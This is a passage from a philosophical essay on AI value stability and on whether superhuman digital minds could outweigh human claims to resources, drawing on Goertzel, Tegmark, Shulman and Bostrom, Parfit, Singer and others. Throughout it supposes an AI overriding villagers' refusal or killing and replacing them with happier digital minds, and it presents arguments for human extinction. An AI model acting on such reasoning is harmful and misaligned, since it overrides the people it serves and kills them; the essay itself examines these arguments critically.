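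Goertzel recognised that an AI whose basic value is life in general might value human life much as people value foetuses or cows. People vary enormously in how much they value cows, and many who sincerely value life still eat them.

Goertzel extends the argument in his 2004 essay, where he groups "Don't kill humans" with "Don't eat yellow snow" as highly specific rules that are relatively unlikely to survive. He also doubts the survival of what Yudkowsky calls humaneness, roughly the qualities that humans wish they had, because it is a large and messy collection of beliefs. He thinks Voluntary Joyous Growth has a better chance. He adds that people cannot reasonably ask the minds that come after a Transcension to follow any particular judgement about a specific situation. Sparing one village is such a judgement, so if he is right, designers might give an AI a lasting concern for choice and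 still be unable to count on it to leave three hundred people their river.

Goertzel called his views speculations and intuitions. He said nobody had a framework for estimating the chance that an AI would lose its Friendliness. He guessed that the chance was extremely high, while Yudkowsky apparently guessed it was fairly low. Goertzel hoped experiments on simple self-modifying systems would settle the matter.

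Two of Goertzel's own remarks also make the argument less comforting than he intended. He says that a lust for power, if somebody programmed it in, would probably persist because it is simple and abstract. Abstractness would then preserve bad values as readily as good ones. He also divides values into easy and hard ones, and expects the hard ones to drift more. Valuing new patterns is easy to build in because an AI can recognise them by a mathematical test, while valuing happiness and life is hard because the AI must first learn from experience what they are. By that reasoning growth should outlast joy, and probably choice too, since he calls choice as much a can of worms as happiness. An agent that kept only growth would have no reason to care that the villagers refused.

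The general idea that simpler values change less has some support. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) compares an egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure, with a hedonic utilitarian. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. Little changes for the utilitarian, but a reasonable egoist must start to care somewhat about people who are only partly him. The utilitarian's value is more stable here because it does not depend on which person has the pleasure. An AI that wants to respect consent must be able to tell people apart, because it has to know whose refusal it is respecting.

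The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, raises the more radical worry that an AI might keep its goal and then discover that the goal has no definite meaning. He imagines programming an AI to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance, but then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and finds that souls don't exist. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already named the general problem. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, so the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent replaces that model.

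Tegmark suspects that "the meaningfulness of human life" could turn out to be undefined, like the soul, and he has the same worry about words such as "good" and "happy". Humans have these words because of how evolution shaped their preferences, so a superintelligence might find no rigorous definition for them. That would undermine Goertzel's joy as well as Yudkowsky's humaneness. Tegmark thinks the only goals programmers can currently write and be sure will stay defined concern physical quantities, such as entropy or the arrangement of particles. He sees no reason to believe any of these would be desirable. Humans are not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI with such a goal could probably achieve it better by eliminating them.

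One reply is that learning what a thing is made of does not normally give anyone a reason to stop valuing it. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this to the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun, which explained why the Sun appears to rise and set but did not change how mornings look. New theories about what things are made of should likewise leave our values alone by default. Villagers still exist after an AI learns that they are arrangements of particles.

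The reply is convincing for villagers and their refusals, because the new theory still includes something real that corresponds to each. It is weaker for souls in heaven, because the new theory may include nothing that corresponds to them. The reply also describes how an agent *should* carry its values over to a new theory, but an AI will do so only if its designers have somehow given it that habit. De Blanc likewise concludes that agents need a well-defined procedure for these crises.

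Tegmark's other main example, contraception, seems to prove less. He says that an AI might come to find protecting human values banal, just as people subvert the goal their genes gave them. But he also explains that people were never loyal to that goal, only to the desires that evolution used to serve it. The example is therefore good evidence that designers may fail to install the goal they intended, but weaker evidence that an agent will drop a goal it really has.

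Goertzel's position changed over the years. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) thought that important goals humans would want an AI to have "might plausibly be preserved" through repeated self-modification, though he stressed that he had proved nothing. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described Friendliness as promoting *human* joy and growth while respecting the autonomy of human choice. This restored the reference to humans that the earlier essays had called too specific to last. They also judged that nobody could guarantee Friendliness.

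Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, says the problem will never have a full solution that is both general and realistic. He distrusts fixed rules because a system's adaptable parts will often get around its fixed ones. He proposes metagoals, which are goals about how an AI should manage changes to its goals. One family relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If every round of revision brings any two possible states of the system closer together by at least some fixed proportion, repeated revision converges on a single state, wherever it began. This would eventually give the AI stable goals, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that they will be close to the ones its designers chose, so a rule that protects the villagers could be permanently lost during revision.

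### A species that chooses to end itself

Goertzel also considers a species that, unlike the villagers, agrees to die. He borrows Nietzsche's idea of a good death, in which a mature mind chooses when to die and makes its death as beautiful as its life. He then imagines humanity recognising that it has made itself obsolete and ending itself gracefully, which he calls the "Tao of Speciecide". Voluntary Joyous Growth counts against killing anyone who has not agreed to die. But if a species would rather give up its matter for some better use, he says, letting it do so is fully consistent with compassion.

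If everyone freely agreed to extinction, the AI would not be overriding anybody. But if nearly all humans agreed and the three hundred villagers did not, ending the species would mean killing the villagers, and Goertzel does not say whether the majority could decide for them.

Goertzel's discussion of politics gives some reason for concern. He considers promising that all humans may go on living on Earth as they do now if they wish. The promise would make a Transcension more acceptable, but he doubts that anyone could guarantee it. The developers could lie about this, persuade people that the risk is worth taking, or go ahead against most people's will. He prefers persuasion, and says that once the majority agrees, "democracy is satisfied and growth is satisfied", though the minority would still be exposed to the risk. Societies often settle risks this way, and perhaps they have to, but a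 majority decision is much harder to accept when the minority faces certain death rather than a risk.

Even unanimous agreement might be worth little. When he develops Smigrodzki's rule, Goertzel remarks that minds often accept rules that are bad for them by their own standards, out of ignorance, stupidity or self-delusion. He therefore wants those minds to become more intelligent, knowledgeable and self-aware. Consent to extinction would need at least as much care, especially if a superintelligence had argued for it and had a use for the matter this would free up. People would find it very hard to tell whether its argument was good or merely persuasive.

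Goertzel says he is being intentionally outrageous to counter what he sees as too much emphasis on preserving humanity. He does not want humans to annihilate themselves to make room for more intelligent beings, and he writes that "in practical terms I would never act against my own species". But he also says he does not know whether humanity's survival is best in general, and he calls his wish for it a very strong personal bias. Voluntary Joyous Growth does not include that bias, so an AI built on the principle would not have it. Designers could add a rule never to act against humans, but Goertzel expected self-modification to remove specific rules of that kind.

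## The argument for giving resources to whoever benefits most

In the illustration of Goertzel's principle, a large enough gain in joy could outweigh any refusal. How worrying that is depends on how large such gains could get. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism by imagining a utility monster, which would always gain far more than others lost. He argued that the theory seems to require that we all end up "in the monster's maw", which he found unacceptable, and his objection needed such a being only to be possible.

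### From one monster to a large population

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, argues that the utility monster is a poor test of a moral principle because we cannot imagine its life even dimly. For one being to outweigh all of humanity, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's.

Parfit then described a monster that we can imagine, a population so large that its total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives, although each member has a life barely worth living, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes". No member gains an extraordinary amount from anything, but total utilitarianism still ranks this population above the smaller one. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

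*Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, replies that these situations cannot arise in a real society. Small improvements for a hundred other people outweigh a trillionaire's loss, so a utilitarian government would not favour the rich at everyone else's expense. This seems right for humans, who benefit less from each extra unit of wealth. It is less reassuring if somebody can build minds whose benefits do not diminish in this way.

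Parfit also answered the general objection that such cases are impossible. Someone who thinks that only the relief of suffering matters must regard the painless destruction of all life on Earth as the best outcome. They cannot defend their view by pointing out that nobody is able to bring this about.

### Copying, cost of living and speed

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could make both kinds of monster real. They consider the name "utility monster" potentially offensive, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. They reserve "super-patient" for a being with a higher moral status than a human's. They describe nine paths by which digital minds could surpass humans, three of which (copying, cost of living and speed) matter on almost any theory of welfare.

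People can keep building hardware for new copies as long as the minds earn enough to pay for it. A population that doubled every month would grow about four thousandfold in a year. Shulman and Bostrom think this could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on. The minds' lives could also be very short. Deleting a mind frees its hardware to run the newest edition immediately, so there would be constant economic pressure to delete older ones. If dying young is a serious loss for a being that could have lived long, these minds would have a strong claim to the resources that would keep them running.

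Shulman and Bostrom add in a footnote that an exact copy may be another instance of the same person, not a new person. If so, a million identical copies might not have a million separate claims.

The cost of living could be lower for digital minds because they need no food or housing and do not fall ill. They could also enjoy virtual goods, which are usually cheaper than physical ones. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 10 × 12 = 120 months of digital life. If a month is equally good for either, the energy produces 120 times as much welfare when it goes to the digital minds. Giving it to the human produces more welfare only if a digital month is worth less than 1/120 of a human one.

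These figures are only illustrative. An adult needs about 100 watts of food energy, so if the digital minds shared only that energy, each would have to run on less than one watt. The average person's total energy use, including heating, transport and industry, is about 2,400 watts, which would allow each mind 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. For the example to hold, engineers would have to at least match the brain's efficiency, and perhaps greatly exceed it.

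*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) claims that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain. Mathers (2022) restated the paper from its authors' point of view in *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*. In his companion post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, he complains that the paper gives little argument and no source for this claim. It seems to him to rely implicitly on the falling price of computer hardware, and he suggests that somebody should check the evidence.

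The example is also easy to misapply because it counts months of life but leaves out what happens to whoever goes without. Suppose energy is short for only one month, and a villager who would have lived another forty years dies for lack of it. The villager loses 480 months, while the ten minds gain only 120. If the shortage is permanent, the comparison favors the minds again, because every further month of the villager's life would use energy that could sustain ten minds for a year.

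A digital mind could think thousands, or perhaps millions, of times faster than a human. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much life someone gets, so a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year gains a thousand years' worth of welfare. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, notes that not everyone agrees that more subjective years mean more welfare.

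Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of technology, so it produces about as much experience per unit of hardware as running a second copy would. But the extra experience goes to a mind that already exists, and that mind can keep using more resources long after a human would have had enough. A person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to ignore the gain. If one mind in the plant asks for the river so that it can run faster, the water would benefit that mind without anyone having to create a new one.

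### Paths that depend on what welfare is

If pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well, designers could create minds with better lives than humans have. These minds could spend more of their time in pleasure, without the boredom and satiety that cut human enjoyment short, and their pleasures could be more intense than any a human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think such intense pleasure is possible. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, and engineers need not copy that imbalance.

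Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist could accept this, but not someone who thinks the best lives contain a balance of different goods. He also doubts that the greatest possible pleasure differs from one mind to another, because it is so hard to say what makes one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. He suggests that the most intense pleasures and pains might be equally intense in every mind that can have them.

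A commenter on Mathers's post replied that one individual's worst suffering might be twenty times as intense as their best pleasure, while another's might be forty times as intense. No scale could then make the two individuals equal in both their best and their worst experiences, and Mathers conceded that this probably defeats his suggestion. The commenter also imagined copying a human brain digitally and changing it step by step so that its experiences became stronger. That could support comparisons for minds built this way, but not for minds whose pleasures work quite differently.

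If welfare consists in getting what you want, designers could give minds high welfare by giving them wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. It seems odd to say that satisfying this wish makes a mind's life go well, and some philosophers exclude unreasonable wishes, such as an obsessive wish to count blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could also have wishes much like ours, for love, knowledge and achievement, and could satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

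Designers might also try to make wishes superhumanly strong, but the paper expresses more doubt about this. An agent's choices show how much it wants one thing compared with another. If we multiply all the numbers that represent its wishes by a million, it will make the same choices, so its choices alone cannot show that it wants anything more than a human does. Methods that give every agent an equal say mostly rule out super-beneficiaries of this kind, though they may give a thermostat as much weight as a person.

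According to other theories, friendship, knowledge, achievement and moral virtue are good in themselves. A digital mind could start with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong, or maintain more and deeper friendships than any human. Mathers asks whether a mind built to maximise one of these goods would have much of the others.

The ninth path is to change the size of the mind. The greatest total welfare comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get bigger, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human size happened to be best. This path also threatens most digital minds, because an agent that cleared the village for a plant full of humanlike minds would have the same reason to clear the plant once it had a better design.

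Shulman and Bostrom say their case is fairly robust because there are so many paths that it would be surprising if all of them failed. That is reasonable insofar as the paths differ, but they all depend on digital minds having welfare, and listing more paths does not make that more likely. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

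### What simple utilitarianism would require

Shulman and Bostrom's most alarming conclusion depends on three assumptions: simple utilitarianism is true, everyone complies with it perfectly, and super-beneficiaries already exist. They conclude that we ought then to transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". The villagers could keep what they needed only while their labour was worth more to the plant than their food.

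The paper recommends a compromise that would leave humans a small share, rather than giving everything to whoever would gain most. It points out that many moral views deny that anyone must make such a sacrifice. Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, often treat giving away your own possessions as generous but not required, and redistributing other people's as forbidden.

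If the super-beneficiaries do not yet exist, someone with a person-affecting view can deny that their absence is a loss. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose argument Shulman and Bostrom report, thinks the time to object is before such beings exist. Once they exist, they might have the strongest claim to scarce resources, so humans have a reason not to create them. An AI that cared only about those now alive could follow this advice and not build the plant, but an AI aiming at the greatest total would count that as an enormous loss.

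The condition of perfect compliance would not help the villagers much either. When people can hide food or fight back, a utilitarian has to count the losses caused by forcing them to give up their resources. But the villagers cannot resist the AI, so those losses might be very small.

### Why rejecting utilitarianism does not settle it

Someone who rejects utilitarianism may still believe in a welfare state and equal votes, and Shulman and Bostrom think these commitments are enough to cause serious problems. Their first example is a universal basic income, a tax-funded payment to everyone that would help make up for unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans and can multiply quickly, they could soon use up the money.

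For example, a state of one million humans might be able to afford to pay each of them 100 a month, when a human needs 50 to live. If nine million digital minds then become citizens, each needing only 1, and the budget stays the same, an equal payment falls to 10. That is ten times what a digital mind needs but only a fifth of what a human needs. Shulman and Bostrom also consider dividing the money according to how much good it does, but this would favour the digital minds even more, since the same sum might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

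Mathers replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people think this is unfair. If humans need more to survive, a state may pay them more. In the example, meeting everyone's needs would cost 50 million for the humans and 9 million for the digital minds, well within the budget of 100 million.

This is a good reply to the claim that fairness itself would push humans below subsistence. It fails once the digital population passes 50 million, because the state can then no longer meet everybody's needs. The state would have to choose between keeping one human alive and running fifty minds, and paying according to need would not settle the choice. The minds' work might enlarge the budget, but if copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware, they would have little left to tax.

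The state could instead limit the number of minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict this, for instance by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support each child. They argue that if such a law would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds. The bond requirement closely resembles Yudkowsky's tentative rule that anyone who creates a new citizen must provide for it. Either rule has to be in force early, because it doesn't address minds that already exist and need power.

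Voting raises a similar problem. If every digital mind has one vote and they vastly outnumber humans, they could control taxation and property law. The villagers could then lose their wood through a legal vote, even if they had legal title to it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of a copy might have to share a single vote with it, which would remove the incentive to make copies to win elections. Most experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited in the first decade after such minds exist. The problem may therefore not arise until later, but whether digital minds deserve a vote does not depend on public support.

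One response is to favour our own kind openly. States already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution, because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They also note that if shared social life justifies partiality, it could justify favouring some digital minds, since people might have closer ties to an AI they work with every day than to a human stranger in a distant country.

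### One being that gains more, or many that gain a little

Mathers's most important objection is that the paper conflates two claims. By definition, a super-beneficiary gets more welfare from a given resource than a human does, but the first path, copying, shows only that there could be a great many digital minds. If a billion digital minds each used as much energy as a human and were each as happy as a human, they would have more total welfare than the villagers, but they would gain no more than the villagers from each unit of energy.

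He is right about this, though he allows that the discussion of copying may just be in the wrong part of the paper. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) keeps similar questions apart by focusing mainly on the number of individuals and treating the significance of their welfare as a separate measure of scale.

The argument still holds if copying is combined with another path. Suppose that digital minds need so few resources to run that each unit benefits them more than it would the villagers, but that each mind soon has all it can use. A fixed population of them would leave some resources for the villagers. If the AI can make new copies, the next unit can always go to a new mind that will benefit as much as the first did. The claim that *all* resources should go to super-beneficiaries needs both copying and minds that take little to run, unless speed or some other path lets existing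 minds absorb resources without limit.

In Caviola and Saad's survey, most experts were sceptical that super-beneficiaries, with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. But the median expert thought that digital minds together could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. That looks much more like Parfit's large population than Nozick's single monster, although its members need not have drab lives. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so these are not predictions for any particular date.

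The survey's definition of a super-beneficiary also differs from Shulman and Bostrom's. It is based on how much welfare a mind can have, while theirs is based on how much welfare a mind gets from each unit of resources. A mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that ran on a hundredth of the energy a human uses would meet their definition but not the survey's. The experts' doubts are therefore weaker evidence against the 120-to-1 example than they may seem. The experts also disagreed about whether digital welfare would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards yes. If many of these lives were bad, total utilitarianism would count against creating them.

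### Whether small claims add up

Even if digital minds together would gain more than the villagers lose, it may be a mistake to add up their gains, because no single being enjoys the total. If a million minds would each be very slightly happier with the river, none of them would gain nearly as much as a villager loses by dying.

Parfit (1978) rejects this reasoning in *Innumerate ethics*. Nobody feels the sum of many people's pains, but he thinks it does not follow that the pains together are no worse than one of them. A rescuer who can save either one stranger or many, without losing anything, ought to save the many. A person may be permitted to put their own life first, but Parfit argues that this permission does not extend to a rescuer with nothing to lose. A Friendly AI is usually in the rescuer's position, so it could not justify favouring a villager on the grounds that the villager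 may favour themselves.

Many people judge that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but that we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) explains both judgements with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. The agent adds up the claims that count on each side and satisfies those with the larger total.

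Voorhoeve (2017) later gives a reason based on sympathy in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*. He argues that we should count a person's claim if we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who faces life in bed and wants to be helped before someone who is dying, but it is much harder to sympathise with someone who wants a headache cured first.

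An AI that followed this principle would not divert the river to make each mind in the plant slightly happier, however many minds there were. This protects the villager against Parfit's large population when each member would gain only a little. But the protection fails when the minds depend on the river for survival, as in the 120-to-1 example. Ten minds that would each lose a year of life have serious claims, so the AI would add those claims up and might well decide against the villager.

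The principle may not stop Nozick's monster either. If the strength of a claim depends on how much welfare is at stake, a mind that stands to lose ten thousand subjective years has a far stronger claim than a villager with forty years left. The villagers' claims could then be too weak to count against the monster's, and a rule meant to protect small groups from large ones would instead protect the monster. A defender could reply that losing one's whole life is always a relevant claim, however short the life. The villagers' claims would then count, but three hundred of them might still add up to less than the monster's.

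Making choices one at a time also creates a problem. An AI might let one villager die to save a thousand minds from severe impairment, then sacrifice the thousand to save a million from something somewhat less severe, and continue until it was preventing very minor harms. Each step could satisfy the principle, but the principle forbids letting the villager die to prevent such minor harms. The AI would have to consider the whole sequence before taking the first step.

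Someone could avoid these difficulties by refusing to add different people's claims together. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* explains that anyone who does this seems forced to deny that we should help the greater number, even in some cases where the weaker claims are serious. Refusing to add claims would protect a villager whose claim was the strongest, but it would also stop the AI from letting one person die to save a million others from paralysis.

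### Giving priority to the worse-off group

In a paper published in *Philosophical Studies*, Hong grants that only welfare makes outcomes good and that agents should bring about the best outcome. He then asks what else a person would have to believe to keep humanity alive alongside super-beneficiaries.

Giving extra weight to the worse off could help humans when they compete for resources with digital minds who already exist and are very happy, but Hong shows that it fails once the agent can use the same resources to create new minds. Suppose the resources that sustain one human with 1 unit of welfare could instead sustain ten digital minds with 100 units each. Suppose also that the agent adds up the square roots of individuals' welfare, so that extra units count for less in a happier life. The human contributes 1 to the total, and the ten minds contribute 10 × √100 = 100.

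He therefore applies the same idea to groups. The agent adds up the welfare of all humans and takes the square root, does the same for all digital minds, and adds the two results. If digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources, it maximises

√(1000y) + √x

where x is the percentage of resources that goes to humans, y is the percentage that goes to digital minds, and x + y = 100. The sum is greatest when y = 1000x, so humans get about 0.1 per cent. Hong concludes that humanity should not be replaced, though its ideal share may be tiny.

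Humans' share depends heavily on the function. If digital minds were a million times as efficient, humans would get about 0.0001 per cent of the resources with the square root. With a logarithm, humans and digital minds would each get half, however efficient the digital minds were. Hong presents his theory as a framework for others to fill in and does not claim to know which function is correct.

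Two other features of the theory are harder to accept. Because the theory takes the square root of each group's welfare, an agent can raise the total just by dividing one group into two. A single group with 1,000 units of welfare scores about 31.6. If someone slightly oppresses half its members, creating two groups with 500 and 499 units, the two groups together score about 44.7. To avoid calling this an improvement, Hong says that populations containing different groups cannot be ranked against each other. He admits the awkward result that creating a new group through oppression does not make the world worse either.

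The theory also needs an account of which groups matter. If each individual is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary priority for the worse off, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like total utilitarianism. Hong suggests looking for features that explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. He also thinks our judgements about fair distribution should help decide which groups count. But he starts by assuming that it is wrong to sacrifice humanity to the monster, and he accepts some strange results "for the sake of human survival". His theory therefore gives people who doubt that assumption little independent reason to accept it.

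Even if Hong is right, the villagers are not safe, because the theory protects the welfare of humans as a group. An AI could take the valley for its plant and make up the loss by giving slightly more to people elsewhere. Human welfare would be as high as before and digital welfare higher, so the world would be better by Hong's formula, even if the three hundred villagers died. They would be safe only if they counted as a group of their own, and Hong leaves open whether a village would.

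## Killing beings and replacing them with happier ones

Hong's formula would let an AI make up for the villagers' deaths by giving more to humans elsewhere. Total utilitarianism would also let it make up for them by creating somebody new. Suppose a villager has 50 units of welfare still ahead of her. The AI can kill her painlessly in her sleep and use the same resources to run a digital mind that will enjoy 500:

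- welfare the villager would have had: −50
- welfare the new mind will have: +500

Replacing her raises the total by 450, so on this view the AI ought to do it. Pain, fear or grief among neighbours would reduce that gain, but would change the answer only if they came to more than 450. Her past enjoyment is not part of the sum, because her death cannot take it away.

Under total utilitarianism, the killing has no merit in itself. If the AI could run the new mind and leave the villager alone, the total would rise by the full 500, and the AI would have to do that instead. Replacement is better only when the two lives compete for the same resources, as they do once the plateau is full.

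### The pig's interest in bacon

Philosophers examined this reasoning about farm animals long before anyone applied it to digital minds. Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, an extract from his book *Practical Ethics*, finds it in an 1896 work by the British essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". If nobody ate pork, farmers would not breed pigs. People who eat pork are responsible for one pig's death, but they also cause another pig to be born. Singer calls this the replaceability argument.

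Whether a utilitarian has to accept such replacement depends on whose welfare counts. Singer says that on the total view, sentient beings are valuable only because they make valuable experiences possible, as if they were receptacles. Breaking one would not matter so long as its contents could be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking this comparison too literally, since pleasure cannot exist without somebody who feels it. On what he calls the prior existence view, we should count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, so the happiness of a pig that would exist only as a replacement does nothing to justify killing the current one.

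Singer points out that the argument has implications most meat eaters would not want to accept. It doesn't support factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit. If creating happy life is good, the argument also implies that we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals. Any reason a meat eater gave for preferring happy people to happy mice would count against meat, because the Earth can generally support more people if they grow plants than if they raise animals.

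Singer meant the example of the mice to embarrass people who defend eating bacon, but with digital minds in place of the mice, the same reasoning supports clearing the village.

### Why Singer exempts those who want to go on living

Singer thinks a being is replaceable unless it is aware of itself as existing over time, and so can want to live longer. A being that is conscious but not self-aware has pleasures and pains but no wishes about its own future. Singer says that if such a being dies in its sleep and another like it comes into existence, from the standpoint of its own awareness this is no different from falling asleep and waking up. Delon reports in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that this sort of contrast between animals and persons is the reason people most often cite for thinking that painless killing need not wrong an animal.

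The villagers are self-aware, so Singer's exemption covers them, as it would any self-aware digital mind that a newer design threatened to displace. The goats on the plateau are a harder case. The philosopher Lori Gruen replied to Singer that a cow walking towards greener grass has an interest in getting there, and that killing her on the way frustrates it. In an answer published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer accepted that such anticipation makes painless killing wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future.

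The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that a utilitarian could exempt anyone from being killed and replaced. Singer, then a preference utilitarian, wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible, weighted by their strength. If other people's preferences can outweigh somebody's desire to live, Hart asked, why couldn't new preferences created to replace that desire outweigh it too?

Singer answered that satisfying a preference someone already has is good, but creating a preference and then satisfying it may achieve nothing. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He suggests treating each unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfaction merely cancels. Killing the villager means the debit for her wish to live is never cancelled. The new mind adds its own debits and, at best, cancels them all. The second line of the sum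 at the start of this section would then fall from +500 to zero.

Nobody gets everything they want, so if unsatisfied preferences count as debits, every life leaves at least a small debit, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer adds a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences. He judges that a universe in which several billion people enjoy love, friendship, knowledge and beauty is better than one that never contains any sentient life. He admits that it is not easy to say what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

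Jeff McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals* that this conflict defeats the exemption. On Singer's view, having a child is permissible only if the good in the child's life can outweigh the child's frustrated wishes. But if such good can outweigh frustrated wishes, the good in enough new lives can outweigh one villager's wish to go on living. She is then replaceable after all, though perhaps only by many new people. Singer could say that no amount of this good outweighs a frustrated wish, but then it would be wrong to have children.

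McMahan also rejects the ledger view, on which satisfying a desire only cancels a debit. This view fits thirst, because most people want water only on the assumption that they will stay alive. But other desires, such as the desire to finish a book, give people a reason to stay alive. He argues that if satisfying these desires only cancelled a debit, it could never make anybody's life good.

In his published reply, Singer conceded that credits can outweigh debits. He claimed only that creating one new being, with a life as good as the victim's would have been, does not balance the victim's thwarted wish to live. That is enough to answer Stephen, whose next pig is only as happy as the last one, but not an AI that offers a life ten times as good, or three million lives for three hundred. McMahan reports that Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, and that a book Singer co-wrote in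 2014 discusses replaceability only briefly and reaches no firm conclusion.

### What death takes from its victim

The first line of the sum counts the villager's death as a loss of 50 units of welfare. Under total utilitarianism, the loss would be exactly the same if a couple decided not to conceive a child who would have had 50 units of welfare. Nearly everyone thinks killing is far worse than not conceiving, and an account of why death is bad might explain the difference.

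Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus deny that death is bad for the person who dies, since nobody is left to suffer from it. On this view, a villager who died in her sleep would lose nothing. But the view does not protect her from being replaced. The AI would still subtract 50 from the total and add 500, because the total does not depend on whether anyone feels the loss.

A more common view is that death harms us by depriving us of the good life we would otherwise have had. On this view, killing the villager has a victim, because she loses 50 units, whereas a mind that the AI never creates does not exist to lose anything. But a total utilitarian can accept this and still support replacing her, because the view measures how much she loses without settling whether a loss to somebody should count for more than a gain that nobody would have missed.

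Death might also be bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts short. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would make a rapid turnover of digital minds worse. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 unit and each death subtracts 10. One mind that lives for a hundred years scores 100 − 10 = 90, but a hundred minds that live for a year each score 100 − 1,000 = −900. An AI that counted this way would be much less willing to delete a mind whenever a better edition appeared. It would not be much less willing to kill the villager, because she will die one day anyway and killing her adds no death. If the new mind is mortal, creating it does add one, but that lowers the gain only from 450 to 440.

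McMahan's own account does better. He thinks the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how strongly psychological connections, such as memories, plans and character, link the being to itself at that later time. A newborn baby may have a longer future than the villager, but it has almost no plans or memories to link it to that future, so its interest in living is weak.

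McMahan gives no formula, but multiplying the two factors illustrates the idea. The villager, with 50 units ahead of her and a connection of 0.9, has an interest of 45. A newborn with 80 units ahead and a connection of 0.05 has an interest of only 4. Many readers will find the result for newborns hard to accept, but McMahan accepts that they are replaceable in some circumstances, particularly when an incurable condition would make their lives short or poor.

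He adds that a reason to protect someone's interest is stronger than a reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone. Suppose we could either save a twenty-year-old, who would then live to eighty, or create a person who would live to sixty. Each choice yields sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for each are equally strong.

This explains why killing is worse than not creating. If protecting an interest counts for twenty times as much as creating the same benefit, the reason against killing the villager has a weight of 45 × 20 = 900, so creating one new mind with 500 units would not justify the killing, but creating two would. McMahan recognizes that large enough numbers will outweigh any such multiplier, and this is one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism altogether. He thinks protecting the villager also requires a constraint on killing.

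### Shiller's case for artificial successors

An AI that wanted better lives in the valley could also wait for the villagers to die naturally. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer human extinction and give them our resources.

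In the replacement Shiller describes, humans would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. He says this is not a defence of killing. He does not ask anyone to commit suicide, want anyone to force the change on people, or claim that people should be prevented from having natural children. He leaves open whether it would be wrong to carry on as we are, and concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

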